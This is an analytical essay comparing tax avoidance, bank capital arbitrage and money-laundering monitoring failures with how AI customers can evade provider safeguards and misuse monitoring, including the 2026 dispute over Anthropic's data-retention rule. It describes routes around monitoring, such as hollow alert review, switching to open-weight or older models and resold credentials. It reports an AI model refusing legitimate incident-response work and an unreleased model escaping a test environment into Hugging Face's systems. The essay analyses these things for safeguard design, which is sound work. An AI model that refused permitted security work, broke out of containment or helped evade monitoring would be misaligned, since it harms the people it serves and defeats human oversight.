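In *Rules and Principles* (2002), John Braithwaite argues that rules are more certain than principles when conduct is simple and stable. When conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, detailed rules accumulate and create new gaps, and he thinks broad principles can then be more predictable. He favours combining the two, with a binding principle and detailed rules under it that show how it applies.

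Critics of standards reply that businesses need to know where they stand before they act. In *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, Freedman argues for a general principle against avoidance, but observes that people in tax often take this demand for certainty to require specific rules. The other common objection is that officials who decide afterwards what a vague standard meant can punish people for something that looked lawful at the time. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* treats this as a problem for enforcement too, because it is hard to justify escalating against a taxpayer over a reading of the law that no court has endorsed.

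Standards also tend to turn back into rules. In the 1980s a British court struck down a tax scheme called Ramsay, in which a circle of loans and sales produced an artificial loss. The judges remarked that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Later schemes took longer and had a business purpose, which advisers made sure to record in the minutes. A British accounting standard requiring companies to report the substance of their transactions took nine years and four drafts to introduce. Companies asked for guidance on how it would apply, and some then treated the worked examples as new rules.

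Officials may also be reluctant to use broad powers. McBarnet found that the British panel that policed company accounts had used this standard only once in roughly ten years, against a small company. The panel worried about losing in court and thought some of its powers too blunt. McBarnet doubts that the threat alone had ended the practice, because people in the field could still point to aggressive accounting that went unchallenged. This suggests that a standard does little to deter aggressive accounting if the enforcer is afraid to use it, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews in one country and doesn't show that standards fail everywhere.

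### An invented rule for AI customers

A provider's terms might include the rule "Customers must retain logs for 30 days and review every alert within one working day." Its purpose is to catch misuse while someone can still stop it. The provider can't easily check whether this happens, so the rule relies on stand-ins, stored text and alerts marked as reviewed.

Under this rule, Fernhill's five weeks of unread alerts would be a plain breach, and so would deleting its logs after a week. Entering false review times would be equivalent to tax evasion. Deleting logs on day 31 would be fine, since the provider chose the retention period and Fernhill is entitled to rely on it.

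In creative compliance, Fernhill might instead pay a contractor for each alert closed, without giving the contractor any authority to suspend an access key or even a number to call. The contractor would review every alert on time and keep perfect records, but the thief would go on writing to tenants. The arrangement would exist only to satisfy the clause. It makes no sense as a way of protecting anyone, just as Repo 105 made no sense as a way of borrowing.

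Ordinary attempts to save work can look like a worse breach than hollow compliance. Suppose Fernhill uses software to rank the alerts, has a staff member read the serious ones within an hour, and checks only a sample of the rest. This breaks the rule, which covers every alert, but it would probably have caught the thief on the second day. Fernhill should ask the provider to agree to the change, though the change doesn't defeat the rule's purpose. The same is true of dropping a product feature that constantly sets off false alarms.

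Nearly every customer wants to save money, so that motive doesn't distinguish these cases. It is more useful to ask whether the firm would have set things up this way without the clause, and whether it would be happy for the provider to know. Lehman's financial controller warned two successive finance chiefs that Repo 105 would damage the bank's reputation if the public learned of it.

Some cases would remain hard to judge. A bank might allow only two of its lawyers to open the logs, which slows every review. It could be doing this to comply with confidentiality rules or to keep anyone from looking. If its own fraud team can read similar records within minutes when the bank itself is the target, confidentiality is a weak justification for the limit.

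The provider could try to stop the contractor arrangement by requiring a written reason for closing each alert, but Fernhill could then give the contractor stock reasons to paste in. Or the provider could switch to a standard, such as "respond effectively to alerts". Customers would reasonably ask what counts as effective, and if the provider answered "within an hour for stolen credentials", some would treat responding within an hour as all they had to do.

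### A faster rule-maker

The most important limit of the comparison with tax is speed. A legislature may take years to amend a statute, but a provider can rewrite its terms in weeks, as Anthropic did with its data rules in 2026. A provider can also cut off a customer it no longer trusts, usually without going to court first. A loophole in a provider's terms may therefore not last long enough to be much use.

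But a provider can only fix a loophole it knows about. Lehman's regulators did not know about Repo 105, and a provider that leaves alerts to its customers may not find out how those alerts are closed. The provider may also hesitate to act against a large customer for fear of losing its fees. Rapid changes also burden honest customers, since a hospital that has spent months getting a system approved doesn't want new terms every quarter. The objection about discretion is arguably stronger here than in tax, because the provider writes, interprets and enforces the rule.

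The sums are different as well. Enron's auditors billed it $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the Fastow partnerships, which was worth paying when the deals could add hundreds of millions to reported profits. Leaving alerts unread might save Fernhill part of one salary, which wouldn't buy much legal advice. A company that gets thousands of alerts a day has more to gain. If incentives are a guide, large customers are more likely to deliberately design around a safeguard, while small ones are more likely to forget, as Fernhill did.

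## Regulatory arbitrage in banking and in AI

A customer that dislikes a safeguard can move its work to a model, contract or supplier that the safeguard doesn't cover, rather than design around it. The equivalent in finance is regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or relabelling an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its risk barely changes.

In *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the legal scholar Victor Fleischer defines the term more broadly, as any restructuring of a deal that exploits a gap between the deal's economic substance and its regulatory treatment. That would include most creative compliance too. The narrower meaning is more useful for AI safeguards, because creative compliance and moving an activity out of a rule's reach need different remedies. Lehman's Repo 105 deals stayed under the accounting rule for repos, and Lehman fitted them to its wording,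 so a better-worded rule might have caught them. If an activity has moved out of a rule's reach, rewording the rule helps only if the new wording extends that reach.

David Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, described regulatory arbitrage in banking in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). Banks were using new financial techniques to lower the risk that regulators measured, with little or no reduction in the risk the banks actually ran.

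Fleischer lists three inconsistencies that make this possible:

- Two sets of rules treat the same deal differently. For example, two countries may each let a different company claim tax deductions for the same aeroplane.
- One set of rules treats two equivalent deals differently. Foreign investors owed 30% US tax on dividends, but not on payments of the same size from an investment bank under a contract that mirrored the shares.
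- The rules change over time, so people can choose which version applies by choosing a date.

Regulatory arbitrage works only if the new arrangement is a close substitute for the old one. The investor with the contract pays the bank a fee, loses money if the bank fails, and can't vote at shareholder meetings. The contract is worthwhile only if the tax saved outweighs these drawbacks. But people will give up a lot to escape a heavy burden. Fleischer mentions small Roman landowners who sold themselves into slavery, because slaves paid no tax, and went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The emperor Valens banned this in 368.

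In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Elizabeth Pollman asks why companies don't engage in more regulatory arbitrage. One limit she has explored is that laws and resources come in bundles, so a company that leaves to escape a law may also lose something it needs. AI providers sell this kind of bundle when they attach their strictest safeguards to their best models.

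### The 364-day credit line

A bank's capital is roughly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), known as the Basel Accord or Basel I, set minimum capital standards that the central banks of the G-10 countries agreed to apply by the end of 1992. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of an ordinary loan to a company.

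Banks had to hold less capital against a promise to lend than against a loan, because the borrower might never ask for the money. Regulators counted a promise lasting more than a year as half a loan, and a promise of a year or less as nothing. Banks therefore wrote many of their promises for 364 days.

They used short promises like these to support conduits, which were separate legal entities similar to Enron's. A conduit bought assets such as mortgages and company loans that typically lasted three to five years. It paid for them with asset-backed commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days, so it constantly had to find new lenders to repay the old ones. Most lenders were money market funds, which want very safe investments, so the bank behind the conduit promised to pay them if new lenders didn't come forward.

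Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain why this promise needed so little capital. If a bank guaranteed payment whatever happened to the assets, regulators required as much capital as for loans on its own books. Banks mostly gave a "liquidity guarantee" instead, which required them to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators took this to cover temporary cash shortages, not bad loans. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a credit rating falling below a set grade, so lenders could almost always get their money out first. The guarantee therefore covered bad loans in practice. Defining default this way was creative compliance, and it made the arbitrage possible.

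Suppose a bank has $1 billion of company loans. Acharya and colleagues assume that capital costs a bank 5 percentage points a year more than short-term borrowing. The table applies that assumption to the different charges, including the 10% rate for short promises that the OCC and other US bank regulators introduced (OCC, 2004).

| How the bank holds the $1 billion | Share that counts | Capital needed | Extra cost per year |
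|---|---|---|---|
| Loans on its own books | 100% | $80 million | $4 million |
| Conduit, promise of more than a year | 50% | $40 million | $2 million |
| Conduit, 364-day promise, US from 2004 | 10% | $8 million | $0.4 million |
| Conduit, 364-day promise, US before 2004 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

The few banks that disclosed their income from conduits earned about 0.1% a year, which would be $1 million here. The conduit therefore makes money only with the 364-day promise. With full capital it would lose $3 million a year. (Most conduits also had a small full guarantee covering 5% to 10% of their assets, so the real saving before 2004 was 90% to 95%.)

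### What happened in 2007

Conduits had about $1.2 trillion of commercial paper outstanding at the start of 2007, and commercial banks sponsored 74% of it. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage investments. Lenders to conduits grew alarmed, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

The banks bore most of the losses. Acharya and colleagues tracked each conduit up to December 2008 and found that every lender with a liquidity guarantee got its money back. Only 2.5% of all the commercial paper defaulted. They estimate that the sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, but they had no data on actual losses and assumed that the assets had lost 5% to 15% of their value.

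They also calculated how much capital the 30 largest sponsoring banks would have needed to hold the assets on their own books. The total was $69 billion, or 6.1% of their existing capital. Citigroup would have needed $7.4 billion, about 8% of its capital. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, would have needed $1 billion, about 80% of its capital. On 17 August it became the first bank to need a bailout.

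These numbers show that the risk stayed with the banks, but not that banks set up conduits to save capital. The study has three main pieces of evidence for that motive.

The best evidence comes from 126 large American and European banks between 2000 and 2006. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets had more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. A drop of one standard deviation in that ratio was associated with extra paper worth about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average of 25%. The pattern did not appear for full guarantees, which protected lenders in almost the same way but did not reduce the capital banks had to hold. If thinly capitalised banks had simply liked conduits as investments, they would probably have used more of both kinds of guarantee.

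The timing also fits regulatory arbitrage. Growth stalled in late 2001, when American accounting officials began reviewing conduits after Enron's collapse. In July 2004 bank regulators confirmed that the light treatment would be permanent. Commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees then rose from $500 billion that September to $900 billion in July 2007, while paper from other kinds of sponsor showed no similar rise.

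Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for conduits as for loans on their books, and banks there sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and they may have differed from other countries in other ways.

The researchers think that requiring banks to hold full capital would have prevented most of the losses, because banks would have had little reason to set up the conduits. The capital itself would not have covered every loss.

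American banks also faced a cruder limit, based on capital relative to total assets, regardless of risk. A 2003 accounting change could have brought conduits into that total. Most large American banks kept them out by selling outsiders a note that bore the conduit's expected losses. Those losses were tiny, and one industry estimate put the notes at 0.1% of conduit assets, so the banks kept the risk of losses far larger than expected.

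Regulators have been narrowing the gap ever since. Clifford Chance's *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026) reports that the latest international standards count short and long credit lines alike, at 40%. But commitments the bank can cancel at any time count at only 10%, so a lighter category remains.

The gap would not have closed by itself, because a difference in regulatory cost can persist however many people exploit it. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) contrasts this with ordinary financial arbitrage, in which traders push two prices together by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. The lighter regulatory treatment remains just as attractive to the next bank until somebody changes the rule.

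### The exits open to an AI customer

An AI customer can avoid a safeguard by switching to the same model under different terms, an older model, another provider, a model it runs itself, or resold access. The published evidence is much better on which of these options exist than on how many customers use them.

Getting the same model on different terms is the closest parallel to the 364-day credit line, because the customer gives up no capability. For example, a company that moves from the Gemini API to Google Cloud under a master agreement may be able to use the same Gemini model with less monitoring. Google may know its master-agreement customers better, in which case the lighter monitoring partly reflects lower risk.

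The rules that apply can also depend on how a customer describes its work. Anthropic's temporary zero data retention is for internal business applications, so two workspaces (separate areas of one customer's account) could fall under different rules if one served staff and the other ran a product. This is arbitrage if the customer changes only the description, but not if the two uses really carry different risks.

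Anthropic applies the same retention rule to its Covered Models on every platform, so customers can't avoid it by moving to another cloud. The providers' documents don't show how many customers have changed platform or contract to avoid monitoring, and any who switched may have done so for a discount.

Anthropic's retention requirement applies only to the models on its list, so a customer can avoid it by using an older model that isn't listed. The customer gives up whatever the newer model does better, which may be very little for drafting rent reminders and a great deal for finding flaws in software. Anthropic's fallback for refused requests suggests that an older Claude model can replace a newer one for some work, but because Anthropic designed that fallback, it doesn't show that customers use older models to escape monitoring. This option also tends to disappear as providers retire old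 models and add new ones to their lists.

A customer can switch to another provider, but must then rewrite its instructions and test everything again, and the new model may be worse at the job. Switching is easier within a cloud platform such as Bedrock. OpenAI and Anthropic competed over data retention in 2026, which suggests that both expected customers to compare terms. It doesn't show how many customers would leave.

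Some developers release open-weight models, publishing the numbers a model learns in training (its weights) so that anyone with suitable computers can run it. When a customer runs such a model itself, no provider sees the traffic, and the only monitoring is whatever the customer sets up.

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response.

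This work was legitimate, so it isn't an example of misuse evading a safeguard. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because running open-weight models is its business. Cisco Talos concedes that most organisations could not do the same at short notice. Buying the specialised chips can take months, and most security teams have nobody who knows how to run them. Customers can rent machines instead, but dedicated capacity is often scarce.

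Cisco Talos nonetheless advises security teams to keep a model under their own control for work that their main model refuses. Such a team would still use the stronger main model for most tasks, so a provider that counted only closed accounts would miss the work that had moved elsewhere.

Someone who buys access from a reseller can use a strong model without the provider knowing who they are. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a group it accused of using customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services and reselling the access. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the credential thefts it reported involved resale.

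The buyer loses no capability if the model is genuine, but the service may stop at any moment and the reseller may be able to read everything. A bank or hospital could hardly accept those risks, but a fraudster might, so this exit is most useful to the people whom identity checks are meant to keep out. Using it is closer to tax evasion than to arbitrage, because it depends on hiding a breach of the rules. It removes only some of the protection, since any classifiers on the stolen account still screen each request and monitoring may detect the change in the account's traffic.

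### Does a strict safeguard only move the risk?

Critics of strict safeguards cite these exits to argue that if customers can leave, a strict provider loses revenue and merely moves the danger elsewhere.

Suppose 100 people would misuse a strong model, each doing 10 units of harm. The provider adds a safeguard that prevents 60% of the harm that those who stay would otherwise do. Forty people leave for a weaker model, with which they can do only 4 units each. The 60 who stay now do 240 units of harm and the 40 who left do 160, so the total falls from 1,000 to 400.

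If the other model improves until each customer who leaves can do 9 units of harm, the total is 600. The safeguard achieves nothing only if everyone leaves and the alternative serves their purposes equally well. It could increase harm if the alternative is equally capable and lacks protections that the first provider already had.

So the claim depends on how many people leave and how much capability they lose. Where the strict provider's model is far better, the claim is wrong for any harm that requires the extra capability. An attacker who has to use a weaker model may fail to find a flaw in a company's network, or take so long that the company finds it first. Most legitimate customers would also be reluctant to leave, so the safeguard would still cover cases where their credentials are stolen or their agents malfunction.

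The banking evidence supports this. A conduit was an almost perfect substitute for a bank's own books, since it held the same kinds of loan and the same bank bore the losses. Even so, on the researchers' figures, full capital charges would have turned a small profit into a loss. When growth stalled after 2001, other kinds of sponsor did not rush in, though the activity may have moved to markets that the study didn't cover. An AI customer that gives up a much better model loses far more than a bank did by using a conduit.

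The protection weakens as rivals catch up. Cisco Talos argues that open-weight models have already closed most of the gap in reasoning that once made closed models' strict safeguards worth tolerating. Talos gives no measurements, and Cisco sells security products to the teams it is advising. The best open-weight models were still some months behind the leading closed ones in late 2026. On that estimate, a strict safeguard on a new model gives months of protection against people willing to switch. Those months are valuable mainly if defenders use them to repair software.

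Cisco Talos also states, without citing a source, that state-sponsored hackers moved to models they ran themselves after providers banned them. If so, they probably had to use weaker models, which could limit what they can do. But the providers can no longer watch them, warn their targets or learn their methods, so the hackers could be harder to find. Which effect matters more depends on how much the providers were learning and whether they shared it with anyone who could act on it.

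A weaker model doesn't reduce every kind of harm. A small open-weight model could have written the letters that Fernhill's thief sent, and the tenants would have lost just as much. The thief mainly gained a free account from Fernhill, and possibly cover among similar letters. For fraud like this, the capability gap between models hardly matters, and a strict safeguard helps only if it catches people before they switch models or if they don't bother to switch.

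If all providers adopted the same strict rules, customers would gain less by switching between them. This was part of the appeal of the Basel Accord's common minimum for banks, but banks then used off-balance-sheet conduits to get around it. Under a common minimum for AI providers, customers could still switch to open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where no provider can enforce the rules.

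## Monitoring systems that run but protect little

A customer can also stay with its provider and leave every monitoring system on, but get very little protection from them. Banks, the closest precedent for AI monitoring, have done this with the software they use to detect money laundering (moving criminal money around to disguise where it came from). The law requires banks to monitor, but they largely choose what the software covers, how easily it raises an alert and how many people read the alerts.

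Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury agency that enforces the act. Large banks use software that checks transactions against rules called scenarios. One scenario might flag accounts that take in a lot of cash and send it abroad within days. When transactions match a scenario, the software raises an alert, and an analyst either closes it or passes it on for investigation. If the investigation supports the suspicion, the bank files a suspicious activity report, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts, and it may close the account.

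### Four shares multiplied together

Monitoring stops misuse only if every step works, so a rough measure of the protection it gives is:

protection = share of traffic covered × share of true cases flagged × share of those flags properly reviewed × share of those reviews that lead to action

Suppose a monitoring system covers 90% of traffic and flags 60% of the misuse in it. Staff properly review 90% of those flags and act on 80% of what they review. The system then stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 39%, of all misuse. If the company cuts staff, and those who remain review only 20% of the flags and act on half of those, the system stops only about 5%. An audit of the detector would not reveal this drop, because the detector hasn't changed.

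At that point, improving the detector to flag 90% of true cases instead of 60% would raise protection only from 5% to 8%. Going back to reviewing 90% of the flags would raise it to 24%.

The formula assumes that misuse is spread evenly between covered and uncovered traffic, but a bank may leave out traffic because it is low-risk, and criminals who learn of a gap will use it. It also ignores delay, so a review after the money has gone counts as much as a prompt one.

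### What TD Bank's software did not check

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to run an inadequate monitoring programme. It agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Its supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), imposed a separate $450 million penalty and capped the bank's assets.

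TD Bank admitted in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* that its software did not check 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion between January 2018 and April 2024. These were 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. The software skipped most cheques, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments through the network that American banks use for wages and bills. The unchecked transactions included both lower-risk and higher-risk ones, so the bank didn't necessarily miss 92% of the laundering.

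Staff repeatedly pointed out the gap. In 2012 they proposed scenarios for the domestic payments, and an executive rejected the proposal. Others tried again in 2019 and 2020. But senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat, and the bank spent less on monitoring its American business in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) adds that the bank's internal assessments after 2017 wrongly listed these payments as covered. The software did check the small share that went abroad, and nobody tested whether it checked the rest. (TD neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings beyond the facts in its guilty plea.)

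TD's monitoring of Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, shows how a system can cover payments and still flag almost none of them. TD launched Zelle in 2017, and in 2020 it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These raised an alert if a personal customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But Zelle customers could move only $10,000 in any 30 days, so hardly anyone could trigger an alert. In July 2021 TD executives correctly told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. According to FinCEN, the bank expected these scenarios to produce fewer than ten alerts a month, from a service that carried over $75 billion in about six years.

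Managers also let cost determine which countries the software treated as high-risk, approving only changes that would reduce the number of false alarms or leave it unchanged. FinCEN found that adding every high-risk country to the scenarios for cash machines would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250%.

### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest in the country, directly capped the number of alerts from its monitoring system. In 2018 its parent company accepted a $528 million penalty, and prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal charges for two years (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*).

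In a *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the company admitted how the limits worked. One of the bank's tools scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank set the tool to produce a fixed number of alerts, as the software's vendor had recommended, instead of investigating everything above a chosen score. It cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. Managers wanted investigators to concentrate on a second tool, a set of 22 rules that was better at finding suspicious activity. Their argument was reasonable, but the bank also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts. For much of this period it had only 25 to 30 investigators.

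The bank's new head of anti-money-laundering arrived in 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number. In February 2013 staff complied creatively, replacing it with a minimum score chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The bank now had the kind of threshold that regulators expected, but it investigated about as much as before.

U.S. Bank's own tests gave it good evidence that its caps were too tight. In below-threshold testing, investigators review a sample of transactions that only just failed to trigger an alert. If many of them need reporting, the bank should lower the threshold. By October 2009 U.S. Bank had tested 47 such transactions and reported 17, or 36%. In November 2011 an employee told the head of anti-money-laundering that the reporting rate over the past year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four rules tested.

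The staff who ran the tests wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators for the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the testing. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of these customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway, but fewer than half had done so in the small sample behind that claim. The main reason was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank lacked the staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the OCC might read them.

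The samples came from just below the threshold, where suspicious activity should be most common, so these rates don't mean that a third or more of all the bank's unflagged transactions were suspicious. A report also records a suspicion rather than a proven crime. But the transactions just below the threshold are the right ones to check when deciding whether to move it.

The bank later re-examined some of its old transactions, mostly in blocks of six months. This produced about 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering more than $700 million. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) traces 1,528 of the late reports to suppressed alerts. The whole exercise produced about eleven alerts for every report. Staff have to read all eleven, which gives an idea of how much work the caps saved.

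TD executives discussed a similar case, the February 2018 settlement of an American bank that had stopped its below-threshold testing. The Department of Justice doesn't name the bank, but the date and details match U.S. Bank. One executive assured an oversight committee that TD did this testing for every scenario. But TD had effectively stopped by the start of 2018, and over the next five years it tested only one of about 40 scenarios.

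### Unread alerts and open accounts

People who see a lot of false alarms tend to pay less attention to the next one, a problem known as alert fatigue. Monitoring can also fail because there are too few people to review the alerts, as happened at U.S. Bank. In June 2013 the bank's software flagged more than 57,000 customers for their wire transfers, possibly counting some of them twice, and staff investigated fewer than 100, or less than 0.2%. Even perfectly alert reviewers could have caught very little at that rate. The bank did try to pick out the alerts most worth investigating, so it probably caught more than 0.2% of the true cases.

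TD had more than 70,000 alerts waiting for review in 2018, according to FinCEN. The bank brought in contractors to help clear them, and employees complained that the contractors' work was "sub-par, shoddy, and incompetent". A bank can evidently clear alerts without reviewing each one properly.

The unread warnings that cost TD the most concerned Da Ying Sze, who laundered more than $470 million through the bank, largely by depositing cash in accounts that other people had opened for him. Throughout 2020, the officer in charge of TD's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act received regular reports on large cash dealings that repeatedly flagged accounts linked to Sze. The officer was the only person receiving the reports, but didn't read them carefully, believing that other executives were getting them too. Fernhill's alerts went unread for much the same reason, since everyone there could assume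 that the queue was somebody else's job.

Branch staff had noticed Sze without any software. One branch manager wrote to another in August 2020, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Staff also sent formal referrals to the investigators. According to FinCEN, a manager told staff to stop for six months because an investigation was already under way, and some took the silence that followed in such cases as approval. Better detection would have added little, because the bank had already detected Sze several times.

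Even when investigators decided to close an account, it often stayed open. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting to be closed received more than $5 billion. In October 2018, investigators asked to close the accounts of a brokerage firm that had carried out over $200 million in suspicious foreign transactions, but the bank didn't close them until the following July. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed all requests to close retail accounts. The queue for these reviews grew partly because investigators were catching up with their alerts and so were sending more requests.

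### Too many reports

Heavier fines for missed reports can make the reports useless. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that pays to monitor a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank didn't report, but never for a needless report.

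For example, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transactions involve laundering and that the bank's signal is right 80% of the time. The bank then gets a warning about 80 of the laundering transactions and 180 of the innocent ones. If it reports only those 260, 31% of its reports involve laundering, compared with 10% of transactions overall. If it reports all 1,000, the reports don't help the government tell which transactions involve laundering.

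The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. A transaction with no warning still has a 2.7% chance of being laundering (20 out of 740). Suppose the government would uncover that laundering one time in ten, and filing a report costs the bank $100. With a fine of $37,000, the expected cost of not reporting is also $100 (2.7% × 10% × $37,000). With a larger fine, the bank saves money by reporting everything. But if the fine is below $9,500 and monitoring costs $50 a transaction, the bank is better off not monitoring at all.

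In the model, prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first, but then fall back to where they would be if banks didn't monitor. Society ends up worse off than with no fines, because the banks still pay for monitoring and reports that help nobody. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also concludes that fines should go down when laundering becomes more harmful. The government will then investigate harder, so a bank that stays silent is already more likely to be caught.

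American figures fit the model. Fines rose steeply from the mid-1990s. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these figures cover one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases, such as different priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

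Pressure on banks doesn't have to ruin their reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that the authorities had inspected with changes at other banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. It may matter that an inspector can look at how a bank reaches its decisions, whereas the fines in Takáts's model punish only missed cases.

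A provider that sends alerts to its customers could cause the same problem. If it expects blame for misuse that its detector misses, but none for wasting customers' time, it has a reason to flag almost anything. Reviewing a sample of cases from each side of the alert threshold would help show whether it flags too much. The threshold is probably too low if reviewers find almost nothing suspicious just above it, and it is too high if they find a lot just below it, as U.S. Bank did.

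### Where AI customers differ from banks

AI customers face much the same temptation as these banks, because they pay for reviewing alerts while outsiders suffer most of the harm from a missed case.

Banks, however, have more control over detection than AI customers do. TD and U.S. Bank could influence all four shares in the formula, while an AI customer that receives alerts from its provider's detector mainly controls the last two, review and action. With the invented rates, lowering those two alone cuts protection from 39% to 5%.

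Banks are supervised more closely than most AI customers. A bank has a legal duty to report suspicious activity, and the OCC regularly examines whether it does. Individuals can be liable too. FinCEN fined a former U.S. Bank risk officer $450,000 for failing to prevent the bank's violations. Most AI customers have no supervisor that checks how they handle misuse alerts, and no general duty to report misuse of a model to a public authority. A provider may have only the customer's word for what happened to an alert, whereas a tax office can check a return against what employers and banks report separately.

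Both banks hollowed out their monitoring for years despite being supervised. The OCC's examiner repeatedly warned U.S. Bank against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, and the chief compliance officer hid the caps. The OCC also recommended an independent check of the software. The employee who managed the software wrote the check himself and asked a colleague to sign it. He said that outside auditors would cost tens of thousands of dollars and that "until we are forced to go there", the colleague would do. Since banks did this even with an examiner asking questions, an AI customer with no examiner could easily do the same.

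AI customers sometimes have a better reason to read their alerts than TD did. Launderers brought TD business, and one sales team called a relationship with cash-heavy customers "lucrative". A thief who steals Fernhill's access key brings it no business and runs up its bill, so Fernhill would want to know. It has much less reason to investigate a letting agent who pays on time and uses the product to cheat tenants.

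Prosecutors bring cases against the worst offenders, so the TD and U.S. Bank cases show how monitoring can fail but not how often it does. Similar cases would be hard to establish against an AI customer. Investigators had the banks' internal emails, and U.S. Bank still had records of its old transactions, so it could count the reports it should have filed. Fernhill deleted its logs after a week, so it could not have reviewed older activity in this way.

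## The 2026 dispute over retaining customers' data for misuse monitoring

Fernhill deleted its logs after a week because nothing required it to keep them longer. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30 days' storage a condition of using its most capable models. By late November, it was letting eligible customers hold the data and review the alerts themselves. This dispute has a fuller public record than any other over a mandatory AI safeguard, though much of that record comes from the two companies competing over it.

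### The rule of 9 June

Anthropic designates a model as a Covered Model when a large increase in its abilities, for example in cybersecurity, makes misuse more dangerous. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional safeguards. From 9 June, Anthropic required that all prompts and outputs for these models be stored for 30 days.

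Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, which had to turn on storage in any workspace where they used Fable 5. They could keep zero data retention in workspaces that used older models. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored text stayed with the cloud company.

Anthropic had been working towards a change in data retention for months. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, its leadership received an internal report on 29 March about how such changes could improve safeguards. By 5 May the company had begun a major project to change retention for certain future models.

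In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of what stored text can reveal. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. An ordinary system administrator might ask either question, but the two together could be part of an attack.

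The best evidence for the rule comes from Anthropic's mid-August risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary written for security staff, describes attackers using compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, after checks on single requests had failed. The account is Anthropic's own, and it gives no rate for such cases.

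Other evidence supports the rule less well. Pogorelec mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case comes from Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, whose cases all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. None of these is a Covered Model, so the new rule did not apply to them. Fable may still need monitoring more than these models do, since it was available for less than three of the nine months the report covers and so had less time to appear in its cases. But attackers evidently don't need a Covered Model to run a long campaign, and customers can still get zero data retention on other models.

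### What customers objected to

Many of the businesses Anthropic consulted said that a large company may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing when it lets a new supplier hold its data. Those in regulated industries also objected to human review. Anthropic's log of its reviewers' access didn't resolve this objection, because a log doesn't give a reviewer permission to read privileged or confidential material.

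*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have required exposing its private test questions. It also reports that many businesses declined to use the model, but gives no number.

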